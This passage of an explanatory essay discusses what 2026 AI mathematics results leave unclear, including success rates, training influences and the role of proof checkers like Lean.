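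Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In AI research, for example, testing a new training method takes an expensive run and gives a noisy result that may not hold at a larger scale. Anthropic's agents had an unusually good substitute when they looked for better weak-to-strong training methods, because they could have their predictions scored an unlimited number of times. Even so, one of their better methods made no clear difference to a production model.

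### What the finished results leave hidden

The mathematical results of 2026 became news because they were successes. If each of OpenAI's 372 groups answers one of the roughly 4,000 problems, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. To judge how inventive the model is, outsiders would need to know how the problems it failed to solve differ from those it solved. The unsolved problems might have required a new idea, or they might just have been longer.

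Outsiders also know very little about how the companies trained these models. The models presumably learned from most published mathematics, then practised on problems with checkable answers. When a model applies a theorem from one field to another, it may have learned the theorem by copying and the habit of trying such combinations through outcome rewards, but the finished proof can't confirm this. Researchers could separate the two influences in Go by training one network on human games and another by self-play, and DeepSeek could do so by leaving out the worked solutions. None of the 2026 results included such a comparison, so they can't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable.

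It is unclear how much the proof checkers contributed to the discoveries. OpenAI released only some of its October proofs with Lean versions and promised more as it obtained them, so the model evidently found some proofs without first writing them in Lean. But it may have learned what a sound argument looks like from years of training with machine-checked proofs. Byrnes doubts that language models can develop useful new concepts without an outside check, but a model trained against a checker might carry the benefit into work that no checker covers, though nobody has yet shown how far.
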